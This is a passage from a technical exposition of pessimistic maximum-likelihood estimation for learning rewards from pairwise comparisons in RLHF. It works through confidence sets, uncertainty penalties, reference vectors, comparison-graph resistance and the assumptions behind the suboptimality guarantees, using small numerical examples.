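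Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to R_max⁷, up to logarithmic factors, when win probabilities are linear in known features. They extend the result to more general models in an appendix. Whether the seventh power is an improvement depends on the range. In the pairwise analysis the error is proportional to 1/γ, so the number of comparisons grows roughly like exp(2R_max). At a range of 4, the seventh power is 16,384 and the exponential is 2,981. At a range of 10, they are 10 million and 485 million. These figures leave out the constants, but they suggest that the gain is confined to very lopsided preferences.

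Chen and colleagues also ran a small test of the idea on an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained it over several rounds in two ways, drawing either both responses from the current policy or one from the starting model. After the second round, the win rates against the starting model were almost equal, at 87.0% and 86.8%. The average reward was −3.35 when both responses came from the current policy and −4.09 when one came from the starting model. This fits the claim that comparisons with a weak opponent soon become uninformative, though it is a single experiment with a learned reward model as the judge.

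According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), later online work avoids the exponential dependence by minimising preference regret, which measures lost win probability instead of lost reward. This is an easier target because, against a response with reward 0, choosing a response with reward 5 over one with reward 6 loses a full unit of reward but less than half a percentage point of win probability. The online regret bound in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still contains a factor √κ, where κ plays the role of 1/γ. When κ is 405, √κ is only about 20, but it still grows exponentially with the reward range.

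A learner with a fixed dataset cannot choose new opponents, so SE-POPO's solution is unavailable to it. It can still benefit from a sharper analysis. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove an inequality for the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If |z| ≤ a and |w| ≤ b, then

|σ(z) − σ(w)| ≥ |z − w| / ( 5.09 · max(|b − a|, 1) · exp(min(a, b)) ).

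Here z can stand for a true reward gap and w for an estimated one. The exponential depends only on the smaller limit, and the amount by which the larger limit exceeds it adds only a linear factor. If no true gap exceeds 1 but the family allows gaps up to 10, the usual argument multiplies errors in win probability by as much as 22,000 to convert them into reward errors, while this inequality multiplies them by about 125. The inequality depends only on the shape of the logistic curve, so it also holds for offline data, and it shows that setting B larger than necessary increases the error bound far less than γ implies.

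Kim and colleagues give a stronger result for a training procedure that collects a new batch of comparisons from the current policy in each round. Once a batch is large enough, an overly large bound introduces only a logarithmic factor, although a factor exponential in the true range remains. The result requires the batch to determine the reward accurately in every direction of the feature space. The three-option dataset does not meet that condition, because the estimate for option 3 changes whenever the bound does.

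They also prove a lower bound for offline learning. For any method that uses only n pairs drawn from the starting policy, the worst-case KL divergence from the target policy is at least of order C/n once n is large. C measures how poorly the starting policy covers the target, and in their construction it grows like exp(R), where R is a limit on the size of the reward parameters divided by the KL coefficient β. The exponential arises because the starting policy almost never produces some of the responses that matter, so a sharper inequality for the logistic curve cannot remove it. However, the bound applies to recovering the whole target policy, while pessimistic MLE is meant for the easier task of finding a policy whose reward is close to the best.

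## Computing the confidence interval and lowering the reward

The bounded fit puts option 3 of the three-option dataset at +2, although its true reward on that scale is −1. The remaining steps of pessimistic MLE work out how far off such an estimate could be and lower it accordingly. Zhu and colleagues set them out as Algorithm 1 of the 2023 paper:

1. Compute a covariance matrix Σ from the feature differences of the compared pairs.
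2. Bound the distance between the estimated parameter θ̂ and the true parameter θ*.
3. Form the confidence set, which contains every parameter within that distance of θ̂.
4. Find the lowest value that each policy could have under any parameter in the set.
5. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

### The covariance of feature differences

For comparison i, let xᵢ be the feature vector of one response minus that of the other. Then

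Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ) / n.

If the estimate is off by Δ, then ΔᵀΣΔ is the average squared error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs. Its square root is the ‖Δ‖ used in the earlier curvature argument.

In the three-option example, option 1 has the feature vector (0, 0), option 2 has (1, 0) and option 3 has (0, 1). The two entries of θ are then the rewards of options 2 and 3 relative to option 1. With 1,001 comparisons, nΣ is diagonal with entries 1,000 and 1. An error of 0.1 in option 2's reward therefore counts as much as an error of 3.2 in option 3's.

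Σ does not depend on the annotators' verdicts, so a developer can compute it before they judge any pairs, and the estimate of option 3's reward is equally uncertain whether option 3 won or lost its comparison.

### The bound on the estimation error

Lemma 3.1 of the 2023 paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

Here d is the number of features, γ is the smallest curvature that the bounded family allows, and C is a constant that the paper does not specify. The distance on the left uses Σ + λI instead of Σ, where λ is a small number added to each diagonal entry of Σ. Setting λ to zero makes the argument easier to follow.

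The curvature argument has already given ‖Δ‖ ≤ s/γ, where s is the size of the loss's slope at the true parameter. What remains is to bound s. Each comparison contributes its xᵢ to the slope, multiplied by the difference between the verdict (1 or 0) and the true probability of a 1. These differences average zero and never exceed 1 in size, so they largely cancel over many comparisons. In the matching measure, s² is a weighted sum of their products. The matrix of weights has a trace of at most d/n, which limits the average of s², and a largest eigenvalue of at most 1/n, which limits how far s² is likely to rise above that average. A standard tail inequality combines the two:

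s² ≤ C₁ · (d + log(1/δ)) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing s by γ gives the lemma.

With two features, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% (δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.01) widens the bound in this formula by only 15%. Adding features widens it more, because each one adds its own noise.

The lemma generalises a theorem from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), in which every option has its own parameter. The theorem's high-probability bound multiplies d by log(1/δ), whereas the lemma's adds the two. Shah and colleagues also prove that no estimator can have an average squared error in this measure below the order of d/n, whichever pairs the annotators compared. The choice of pairs doesn't affect this limit because the measure gives little weight to rarely compared pairs. An estimate can therefore satisfy the lemma's bound and still be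 badly wrong about option 3.

### The lowest value of a policy

With λ at zero, the bound is k/√n, where

k = C · √(d + log(1/δ)) / γ.

The confidence set is an ellipsoid centred on θ̂. In the three-option example it contains every pair of rewards with

1000 · (r(2) + 1)² + (r(3) − 2)² ≤ k².

This is an ellipse that extends k/√1000, or about 0.032k, on either side of the estimate for option 2, and k on either side of the estimate for option 3. Later methods replace the ellipsoid with the set of all rewards that fit the data almost as well as the best-fitting one.

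To value a policy π, average the feature vectors of the responses it picks over the prompts, and subtract a reference vector v. Call the result u. Under parameter θ the policy is worth θ·u more than the reference. The lowest value of θ·u over the ellipsoid is

Ĵ(π) = θ̂·u − (k/√n) · √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u).

The first term is the estimated value and the second is the uncertainty penalty. Moving θ from θ̂ in the direction −Σ⁻¹u lowers θ·u fastest per unit of distance, measured in the Σ-norm. The penalty is the total drop in θ·u when θ reaches the edge of the ellipsoid. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest Ĵ.

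In the printed algorithm, the confidence set excludes parameters that exceed the size limit B, but the closed form minimises over the whole ellipsoid. It can therefore give a value below the true minimum over that set. This value is still a valid lower bound, so the proof holds, but some penalties are larger than necessary.

### Penalising the whole policy or each option

With a single prompt, a policy that always picks the same option has the same penalty as that option. With many prompts, Algorithm 1 averages the features and penalises the average. The alternative is to penalise each response separately and average the penalties. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets*, point out that the penalty on the average is never larger than the average penalty, because the length of an average of vectors cannot exceed their average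 length.

Suppose annotators' comparisons give little information about how padding affects reward. A policy picks a response with one unit more padding than the reference on one prompt, and one unit less on another, equally common prompt. The reward of each response is very uncertain. But whatever effect padding has, it cancels across the two prompts, so the policy as a whole should not be penalised for padding.

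This cancellation can also make the penalty too small. Suppose there are a hundred prompts, each with its own copy of the three-option dataset, and a policy chooses option 3 instead of option 1 on three prompts where option 3 won its only comparison. This adds 6 to the total estimated reward. With k = 3, the separate penalties add up to 9, so a learner that penalises each option rejects all three changes. The penalty on the whole policy is only 3·√3, or about 5.2, so Algorithm 1 would accept them. The formula gives a smaller penalty because errors might offset each other, but the policy selected these prompts because all three errors were positive.

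The theoretical k prevents this by growing with √d. A hundred prompts with two free rewards each give d = 200, which raises k from about 21 to about 136 if C is 1. A developer who tunes k by hand on a small problem and keeps that value for a larger one loses this protection.

Li and colleagues study a family of confidence sets that includes both approaches. Their data are numerical rewards rather than comparisons, but the geometry is similar. One member is an ellipsoid whose width grows with √d. Another is a box that limits each coordinate of the error separately, after a change of coordinates based on Σ, and its width grows only with √(log d). When every option has its own feature, the box gives the lower-confidence-bound rule of Rashidinejad and colleagues, which penalises each option according to its own count. Li and colleagues prove that the box's error bound is never worse than the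 ellipsoid's, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof relies on least squares, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to comparisons.

Penalising each response is also easier to implement, because it gives every response a lowered reward that a developer can pass to ordinary reinforcement learning. Algorithm 1's penalty instead depends on the average over all prompts, so the best response to one prompt can depend on what the policy does on the others.

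### Plain bandits and the comparison graph

If there is only one prompt and each option has its own feature, nΣ follows from the comparison counts. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons that include an option, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between that pair. For the three-option data, the rows are (1001, −1000, −1), (−1000, 1000, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). This matrix is the Laplacian of the comparison graph. Every row sums to zero because comparisons contain no information about the overall level of the rewards.

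The uncertainty of a reward gap is then analogous to electrical resistance. If each comparison is a one-ohm resistor between the two options compared, and R is the resistance of the whole network measured between options a and b, then the penalty on the gap between them is k·√R. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) proves that when annotators judge each linked pair many times, the best achievable error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error for every pair of options at once, with one term that depends on the square root of that pair's resistance and another that depends on how well connected the whole graph is.

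Options 2 and 3 are linked only through option 1, and resistances in series add, so the resistance between them is 1/1000 + 1 = 1.001. Almost all of it comes from the side with a single comparison, and the thousand comparisons on the other side cannot reduce that part.

Parallel paths reduce the resistance. Suppose annotators compare options 2 and 3 ten times. The route from option 3 to option 1 through option 2 then has resistance 1/10 + 1/1000 = 0.101, and the direct route still has resistance 1. Together, the two routes have resistance 0.092. The penalty on option 3 relative to option 1 falls from k to 0.30k, although nobody has compared options 1 and 3 again. Extra comparisons never raise a resistance, so they never increase this penalty as long as k stays the same.

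A penalty based on how often each option appears does not account for how the comparisons connect the options. Suppose two groups of options have hundreds of comparisons within each group and one comparison between them. Each option looks well covered, so its count-based penalty is small, perhaps 0.05k. But the resistance between options in different groups is at least 1, so the penalty on the gap between them should be at least k.

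The shape of the graph affects the penalty even when the number of comparisons is fixed. For example, 1,000 comparisons can be spread evenly over ten links between eleven options. If the links form a star, with one option compared against all the others, the resistance from the centre to any other option is 0.01. If they form a chain, the resistance from end to end is 0.1, and the penalty is about three times as large. Shah and colleagues find the same ordering for the total squared error over d options and n comparisons. The error is of order d²/n for a star or a design that compares every pair, and at least of order d³/n in the worst case for a chain or for two groups joined by a single link. Chains and two-group graphs also had the largest errors in their simulations.

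These resistances don't depend on how lopsided each comparison is, so in practice a star works well only if the central option is about as good as the others.

### The three penalised rewards

With option 1 as the reference, the three options have penalties of 0, 0.032k and k. Subtracting these from the estimates 0, −1 and 2 gives the following values.

| k | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Choice |
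|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 2.0 | option 3 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.05 | 0.5 | option 3 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.09 | −1.0 | option 1 |
| 21.3 | 0 | −1.67 | −19.3 | option 1 |

The policy's choice changes at k = 2. At k = 1.5, the penalty lowers the reward of option 3 by more than thirty times as much as that of option 2, but the policy still picks option 3. If the penalty is too small, the policy is the same as it would be without pessimism.

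The ellipse doesn't contain the true rewards until k reaches 3, because the estimate for option 3 is too high by 3. When k is between 2 and 3, the procedure therefore makes the right choice even though its confidence set doesn't contain the true rewards.

The last row uses the theoretical formula with C = 1, d = 2 and δ = 0.05. No reward gap between compared options in this family exceeds 2, so 1/γ is 9.5, and k is √(2 + log 20) times 9.5, or about 21. Because the calculation ignores B, it gives option 3 a value of −19.3, although no reward in the family is below −2. Applying the limit would raise the value to −2 and leave the choice unchanged.

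### The reference vector

Option 1 has no penalty above because it is the reference. The data do not single it out in this way, and a different reference can change the decision. These are the penalised values at k = 3:

| Reference | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | −1.09 | −1.00 | option 1 |
| Option 2 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.00 | option 1 |
| Option 3 | −5.00 | −6.00 | 0 | option 3 |

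With option 3 as the reference, the estimated advantage of option 1 is −2, and the penalty lowers it to −5. Option 3's advantage over itself is exactly zero, with no uncertainty, so option 3 wins for every k.

This can be worse than no penalty. If option 3 had lost its comparison, its estimate would be −2 and the greedy policy would correctly pick option 1. With option 3 as the reference and k = 3, the advantage of option 1 would be 2 − 3 = −1, so the procedure would again pick option 3. The greedy policy fails in 27% of such datasets, while pessimism with this reference fails in all of them.

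Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting a constant vector from all the features does not change the induced policy. The table shows that this is true of the greedy policy but not of the pessimistic one. Their theorem holds for any v, but its bound on the suboptimality depends on how well the data measure the best policy relative to v, so a bad reference makes the bound too weak to rule out a bad choice.

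Leaving out the reference, which means setting v = 0, doesn't solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so comparisons between them measure only the second. With v = 0, the penalty also includes uncertainty about the first feature, and it grows without limit as λ goes to zero. Setting v = (1, 0) cancels the first feature, and the uncertainty of the other response, √(uᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u), is then at most 1.

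For plain bandits, the 2024 paper by Zhu and colleagues gives a penalty formula that uses no reference vector. It divides the Laplacian by n, adds a small ε to each diagonal entry, and computes each option's penalty from the inverse square root of the result. On the three-option data with ε = 0.000001, this subtracts 18.25 from option 1 and 18.26 from option 3. The large part common to both penalties comes from the undetermined overall level and does not affect the choice. The difference between the two penalties goes to zero with ε and never exceeds about 0.14 for any ε, so the formula cannot overturn a lead of 2 unless the penalties are multiplied by a further factor.

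The 2023 paper's rule of thumb is to set v to the most common feature vector in the data. In the three-option data, this is option 1, which appears 1,001 times, compared with 1,000 for option 2. The rule is reasonable for a plain bandit, but a common option can still be poorly connected to the best one, as in the earlier case of two groups with a single link.

For language models the rule is less helpful, because almost no feature vector occurs twice. A single response is also tied to one prompt, and annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. The average feature vector of some baseline policy over all prompts is probably a better choice, and the theorem permits it. Then u is the difference between the new policy's response and the baseline's response, averaged over prompts, and the comparisons measure this kind of difference. The procedure then leaves the baseline only if the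 data give enough confidence that another policy is better.

### The regularisation λ

If the comparisons measure every direction in which the parameter can vary, λ can be zero. In a plain bandit this requires only a connected comparison graph. Otherwise Σ has no inverse, and the penalty in an unmeasured direction would be infinite. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the λ that minimises the final error bound, but that bound depends on the unknown best policy. Their simpler suggestion is

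λ = (d + log(1/δ)) / (B²γ²n).

This makes the two terms under the root in Lemma 3.1 equal, so the error bound is only √2 times larger than with the first term alone. In a direction with no comparisons, the penalty for a vector of length 1 is √2·C·B, whatever the size of the dataset. The penalty for an unknown feature is therefore similar in size to the largest effect that the family allows.

Regularisation is useful for the three-option data, although they do not need it. The two rewards lie between −2 and 2, so θ has length at most 2.83. Setting B = 2.83 and C = 1 gives nλ = 57, which acts on the covariance like 57 extra comparisons of each option with option 1. The penalty on option 3 falls from 21.3 to 4.0, and the penalty on option 2 rises from 0.67 to 0.93. The penalised values are −1.97 and −1.93, both just inside the family's limit of −2. Regularisation therefore restores much of the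 information about B that the closed form leaves out.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

The theorem doesn't give a usable k because C is unspecified. Setting C to 1 doesn't give a usable k for large models either. If the last layer of a language model provides 4,096 features and 1/γ is 9.5, k is about 610. Reducing the penalty on a single feature below 1 would then take about 370,000 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in that feature alone.

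Much of this excess comes from using the lowest curvature everywhere and from covering all directions at once. Large-sample theory suggests a smaller k for a single gap. Han and colleagues prove that, on a sufficiently well connected graph, the error in a chosen reward gap is approximately normal, with a variance equal to a resistance in which each comparison has weight p(1 − p). The standard error for option 2 is 0.071, so a one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.12 below the estimate, compared with 0.67 under the theoretical k. The 0.12 margin corresponds to k = 3.7. Dividing δ among a thousand such gaps to cover them all at once would raise k to about 8.8.

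These values suit penalties on individual options, not on whole policies. The normal approximation also fails for option 3, because its single verdict is far from normally distributed. Han and colleagues note that earlier simulations showed departures from normality on severely unbalanced graphs, even highly connected ones.

Winning streaks give a more direct check. An option that has won all m of its comparisons with the reference has an estimate at the upper limit b and a penalty of k/√m, so rejecting it requires k > b√m. An option whose true reward is 1 below the reference wins three in a row 1.9% of the time and four in a row 0.5% of the time. With b = 2, k must be above 3.5 to reject streaks of up to three and above 4 to reject streaks of up to four. Among a thousand such options with four comparisons each, about five will win all four, so k has to increase with the number of options.

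Once a developer has a plausible range for k, computing the chosen policy at many values shows where the choice changes. With option 2 as the reference, the three-option procedure picks option 3 for k below 2.06, option 1 for k from there to about 31.6, and option 2 for larger k. A choice that stays the same over a wide range is less sensitive to the unknown constant, but it can still be wrong if the reference is bad.

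If the penalty is too small, the chosen responses usually have high reward estimates and large uncertainties, and their predicted advantage tends to disappear when annotators compare them again. If the penalty is too large, the policy stays at the reference even where many comparisons favour another option, and raising k further changes nothing.

The four-option example from the 2023 paper shows how too large a penalty can rule out the best option. After the unlucky verdict on padding, with n = 1,000 and a₃ as the reference, the penalised values are about 1.46 − k for a₁, 1.36 − k for a₂, 0 for a₃ and 0.1 − 0.032k for a₄. The best option, a₄, has the highest penalised value only if k is between about 1.4 and 3.2. Above that range the procedure picks a₃, which has suboptimality 0.1. This is much less than the greedy policy's 1, but the penalty has outweighed the evidence from 999 comparisons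 that a₄ is slightly better. With the theoretical k, about 16 for the two features that vary, the procedure would need roughly 27,000 comparisons to pick a₄.

Held-out comparisons help as little in choosing k as in choosing the bound B, but new comparisons can settle which option to choose. If k = 1.5 leads to option 3 and k = 3 leads to option 1, a developer can ask annotators to compare those two options fifty times. Option 1 would win about 37 of the fifty, and the chance that it fails to win a majority is below one in a thousand. Adding these results to the dataset and refitting would also correct the estimate for option 3, making the choice depend much less on k.

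## What the guarantee promises and what it assumes

Theorem 3.2 of the 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues limits how far the pessimistic policy's reward can fall below the best policy's. The limit depends on how precisely the comparisons measure the best policy, and uncertainty about the rewards of the other options doesn't affect it.

### The theorem and its proof

Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π relative to the reference vector v, and let Ĵ(π) be its lowest value over the confidence set. Write u for the average feature vector of the best policy π* minus v. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that Algorithm 1 picks satisfies

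J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ρΛ,

where

ρ = C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ) and Λ = √( uᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u ).

Here ρ is the radius of the confidence set from Lemma 3.1, and Λ is the coverage coefficient of the best policy, which is small when the comparisons measure that policy well. Their product is the uncertainty penalty on the best policy, so the loss is at most twice that penalty. Zhu and colleagues omit the factor of 2 from the theorem but derive it in the proof.

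The proof splits the loss into three differences, as Jin and colleagues did for numerical rewards:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

- Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most zero, because Algorithm 1 picks the policy with the highest Ĵ.
- Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) is at most zero if the confidence set contains the true parameter, because a minimum over the set cannot exceed the value at one of its members. By Lemma 3.1 this happens with probability at least 1 − δ.
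- J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) is at most two penalties. The true value of the best policy is at most one penalty above its estimate, and Ĵ(π*) is at most one penalty below it.

### Coverage of one good policy

The same split works for the greedy policy with estimated values in place of Ĵ, but the difference for the chosen policy can no longer be dropped. The greedy policy's loss can be as large as the error in the best policy's estimate plus the error in its own estimate. Nobody knows in advance which policy will have the highest estimate, so the bound is useful only if the comparisons measure every policy that might.

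The three-option data with the unlucky verdict show the difference. The reference is option 2, and k = 3 is just large enough for the confidence set to contain the true rewards. The penalty on option 1, the best option, is 0.095, so the pessimistic policy loses at most twice that, or 0.19. It actually picks option 1 and loses nothing. The greedy policy picks option 3 and loses 1. Without looking at the estimates, we can guarantee only that it loses at most 3, because the gap between options 1 and 3 is uncertain by that much.

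Zhu and colleagues remark that the theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one. The confidence set either contains the true parameter or it doesn't, so with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2 · penalty(π)

holds for all policies π at once. Suppose the best response is worth 1 and has a penalty of 0.6, while another response is worth 0.9 and has a penalty of 0.05. Using the best response as the benchmark, the loss is at most 1.2. Using the other one, the policy is worth at least 0.8, so the loss is at most 0.2.

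A policy whose average feature vector equals v has no penalty, so the pessimistic policy is at least as good as that policy, with the same probability. If a developer sets v to the average feature vector of the starting model's responses, the guarantee implies that training does not make the model worse, provided the assumptions hold.

The benchmark policy doesn't have to appear in the data. In the four-option example from the 2023 paper, annotators never judge the best option, a₄, but its coverage coefficient is about 1. Zhu and colleagues deduce that pessimistic MLE loses at most C·log(1/δ)/√n in this example, while the greedy policy's average loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. This upper bound is loose, however. With the theoretical k of about 16, it allows a loss of about 1 at n = 1,000, but the procedure stays at a₃ and loses 0.1.

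### A sample size

To keep the loss below a target t when λ is zero, the theorem requires

n = (2CΛ/t)² · (d + log(1/δ)) / γ²

comparisons. Take 10 features, δ = 0.05, a coverage coefficient of 2, a target of 0.1 and C = 1. The formula then gives about 20,800/γ². If rewards lie between −1 and 1 (LB = 1), 1/γ is 9.5 and n is about 1.9 million. If they lie between −3 and 3, 1/γ is 405 and n is about 3.4 billion.

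The paper's printed formulas give much smaller answers, about 134,000 and 2.5 million, because they omit the factor of 2 and contain the error in γ noted earlier.

None of these figures is a reliable estimate of how many comparisons to collect, because C is unknown and n grows with its square. If C were a third as large, n would fall to a ninth. The large-sample formula for a single gap gives a much smaller n. If p(1 − p) averages 0.2 in the compared pairs, about 22,000 comparisons would bring twice the one-sided 95% margin down to 0.1. Unlike the theorem, which covers all the policies, this calculation covers only one policy chosen in advance.

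The formula is more useful for showing how the required number of comparisons, n, changes. Halving the target error quadruples n, and so does doubling the coverage coefficient Λ. Going from 10 features to 20 raises n by 77%. Better coverage therefore helps much more than a larger dataset of the same kind. If a different choice of pairs halves Λ, the developer needs a quarter as many comparisons.

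### When the rare option is the best

The theorem gives no useful guarantee when the comparisons barely cover any good policy. Suppose option 3 in the three-option example is truly the best, with a reward 1 above that of option 1. With option 1 as the reference and k = 3, option 3's penalised value is −1 if it wins its only comparison and −5 if it loses. The pessimistic policy picks option 1 either way and gives up a reward of 1. The bound allows a loss of 6, which is uninformative because no two rewards in the family differ by more than 4.

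The greedy policy does better here. It picks option 3 whenever option 3 wins, which happens 73% of the time, so its average loss is 0.27. In the original example, where option 3 was worse than option 1 by the same amount, the greedy policy's average loss was also 0.27, while the pessimistic policy lost nothing.

The better rule on average therefore depends on how often rare options turn out to be good. If the rare option is 1 better than option 1 with probability q and 1 worse otherwise, pessimism loses q on average and the greedy policy loses 0.27, so pessimism is better only if q is below 27%. If good and bad rare options were equally common, pessimism would lose 0.5 on average, nearly double the greedy policy's loss.

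### Whether any other rule does as well

Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve much on pessimism when the comparisons cover the best policy. Their Theorem 3.10 considers all problems in which the coverage coefficient of the best policy is at most Λ. For more than six features, Λ of at least 2 and a large enough n, they construct features for which every method has a worst-case loss of at least order

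Λ · √(d/n).

Theorem 3.2 gives the same rate. Its construction uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. On each prompt, a₁ is either slightly better or slightly worse than a₂. Annotators mostly compare a₂ with a₃, and compare a₁ with a₃ in only a fraction 2/Λ² of cases. With d = 30 features, 100,000 comparisons and Λ = 4, there are ten prompts, and a₁ appears in 1,250 comparisons on each. The estimate of a₁'s reward then has a standard error of about 0.06, so no method can reliably tell whether a₁ is 0.03 better or 0.03 worse than a₂.

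The lower bound leaves open whether the exponential factor 1/γ is necessary, because all the rewards in its construction are close to zero, where the curvature is near its maximum of 0.25.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether worst-case results favour pessimism at all. They study bandits with numerical rewards and rank each option i by

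(average reward of i) + α/√nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of records of that option. A negative α gives the pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favours uncertain options. They fix the counts and let any option be the best. For every α within the usual confidence width, the worst-case loss is of order 1/√n_min, apart from logarithmic factors, where n_min is the smallest of the counts. They also prove that no rule can beat that order. By this standard an optimistic rule is as good as a pessimistic one, even though the learner will never get to try the uncertain options.

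This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.10, because the two results are worst cases over different sets of problems. Zhu and colleagues consider only datasets that cover the best policy. Xiao and colleagues also include datasets in which the best option has the fewest records, and on those pessimism fails just as the greedy rule does in the original example.

The rules do differ on individual problems. Let Δᵢ be the amount by which option i falls short of the best option, and let w(n) be a margin of error proportional to 1/√n. Xiao and colleagues derive these bounds, each of which holds for whichever option i makes it smallest, up to a small extra term:

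| Rule | Bound on the loss | Small when the data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Δᵢ + w(nᵢ) | many records of one good option |
| Optimistic | Δᵢ + the largest w(nⱼ) among options worse than i | many records of every option worse than some good one |
| Greedy | Δᵢ + half of each of the two margins above | both |

One well-recorded good option is usually easier to get. Suppose there are ten options, and a random half of them have unlimited records while the others have one each. The upper bound on loss is then lower for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least 99.6%. A rule with a lower upper bound doesn't necessarily lose less, so Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations. With two options, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each did best on half of the problems. As the number of options grew, the share of problems on which pessimism did best of the three rules quickly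 approached 1. With 100 options, optimism did best when the data contained few records of the good ones.

They also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem, even with two options. A rule that demands a clear lead before choosing option 1 does very well when option 2 is better, but correspondingly badly when option 1 is. For any rule, there are problems on which another nearly minimax-optimal rule has a smaller loss by an arbitrarily large factor.

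Pessimism does have an advantage when the loss is judged relative to the difficulty of the problem. Xiao and colleagues measure difficulty by the error in estimating the best option's value when the estimator already knows which option is best. The pessimistic rule's loss is at most a constant times √(log N) times this error, where N is the total number of records. For the greedy and optimistic rules, the ratio of loss to error grows faster than √(log N) on some datasets. The pessimistic rule's guarantee resembles Theorem 3.2, which bounds the loss by twice the uncertainty about the best policy.

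The case for pessimism therefore depends on the data covering some good policy. This assumption is often reasonable for language models, since annotators usually compare responses from existing models, which already write some good ones. Pessimism should find the best of these, but it probably won't choose a better kind of response that the models rarely wrote.

### Rankings of several responses

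Annotators sometimes rank K responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. Zhu and colleagues model this with the Plackett-Luce model, in which the annotator chooses a response as best with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the response's reward, then repeats this with the remaining responses until all are ranked. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

A joint fit of the reward maximises the probability of the whole ranking, while a split fit breaks the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats each as a comparison, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. Zhu and colleagues prove that both lead to a good pessimistic policy, with Σ now averaged over all pairs in each ranking. Their bound for the joint fit contains an extra factor of K², or 81 for nine responses, and the smaller curvature constant noted earlier. They think this bound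 is weaker because their analysis is loose, since the joint fit has the smaller variance with enough data. In a simulation with three features and rankings of four or nine responses, the joint fit had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for nine.

The pairs in a split ranking are not independent, since an annotator who puts a above b and b above c must also put a above c. If the nine responses are equally good, a large-sample calculation shows that one ranking carries as much information as about 12 independent comparisons under the joint fit and 11 under the split fit. A developer who counts all 36 pairs as independent makes the penalty too small by a factor of about 1.8. The theorem for the split fit does not have this problem because n is the number of rankings.

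### Bradley-Terry choices

All of these guarantees assume that some reward explains how annotators choose. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference rates for two pairs among any three responses determine the rate for the third pair. If annotators prefer a to b 73% of the time and b to c 73% of the time, they must prefer a to c 88% of the time.

Suppose instead that they prefer a to b 60% of the time, a to c 60% of the time, and b to c 95% of the time, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. Response a beats both others, but maximum likelihood puts b first, 0.22 above a, because b wins more comparisons in total. More comparisons only narrow the interval around this gap. Siththaranjan and others found that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that also rewards total wins (cited in Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025, *Strategyproof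 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

A developer can detect this by checking predicted win rates against observed ones for each pair that was compared many times. Here the model predicts that a beats b 44% of the time, but the observed rate is 60%. In language-model data, almost no pair occurs twice, so the developer has to group pairs by their features or ask for repeated judgements.

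Differences between annotators can cause the same problem even if everyone agrees about which responses are better. Suppose half the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the other half choose at random. A true reward gap of 4 then looks like 1.05, and a gap of 1.5 looks like 0.66. Now suppose response a is 4 better than c, and b is 3 better than c. If annotators compare a directly with c but link b to c only through a response halfway between them, the fit puts a 1.05 above c and b 1.32 (twice 0.66) above c. It therefore ranks b above a, even though a is better, however many comparisons there are.

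Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model these differences by multiplying the reward gap by a scale that depends on known characteristics of the annotator. The scale is near zero for annotators who guess and negative for those who tend to prefer the worse response. They estimate the rewards and the scale together, derive confidence intervals, and use the lower ends of the intervals in a pessimistic form of best-of-n sampling. Its expected loss shrinks like 1/√n, where n is now the number of comparisons.

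This requires assumptions that Theorem 3.2 does not need. The comparisons must cover every direction in the feature space, and the fitting procedure must start close enough to the true parameters. Part of the scale must also be known in advance. Otherwise, reversing the sign of every reward and every annotator's scale would leave all the probabilities unchanged, and one could not tell from the data which annotators were reliable.

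### Linear rewards on fixed features

The theorem also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If it isn't, the penalty can fail to restrain the policy where the model is wrong. Suppose the only feature is length, and the true reward rises with length up to 300 words and then falls. Annotators compare 100-word responses with 200-word ones a thousand times and prefer the longer response 62% of the time. The fitted reward rises by 0.5 per hundred words, and with k = 3 the penalty is 0.095 per hundred words.

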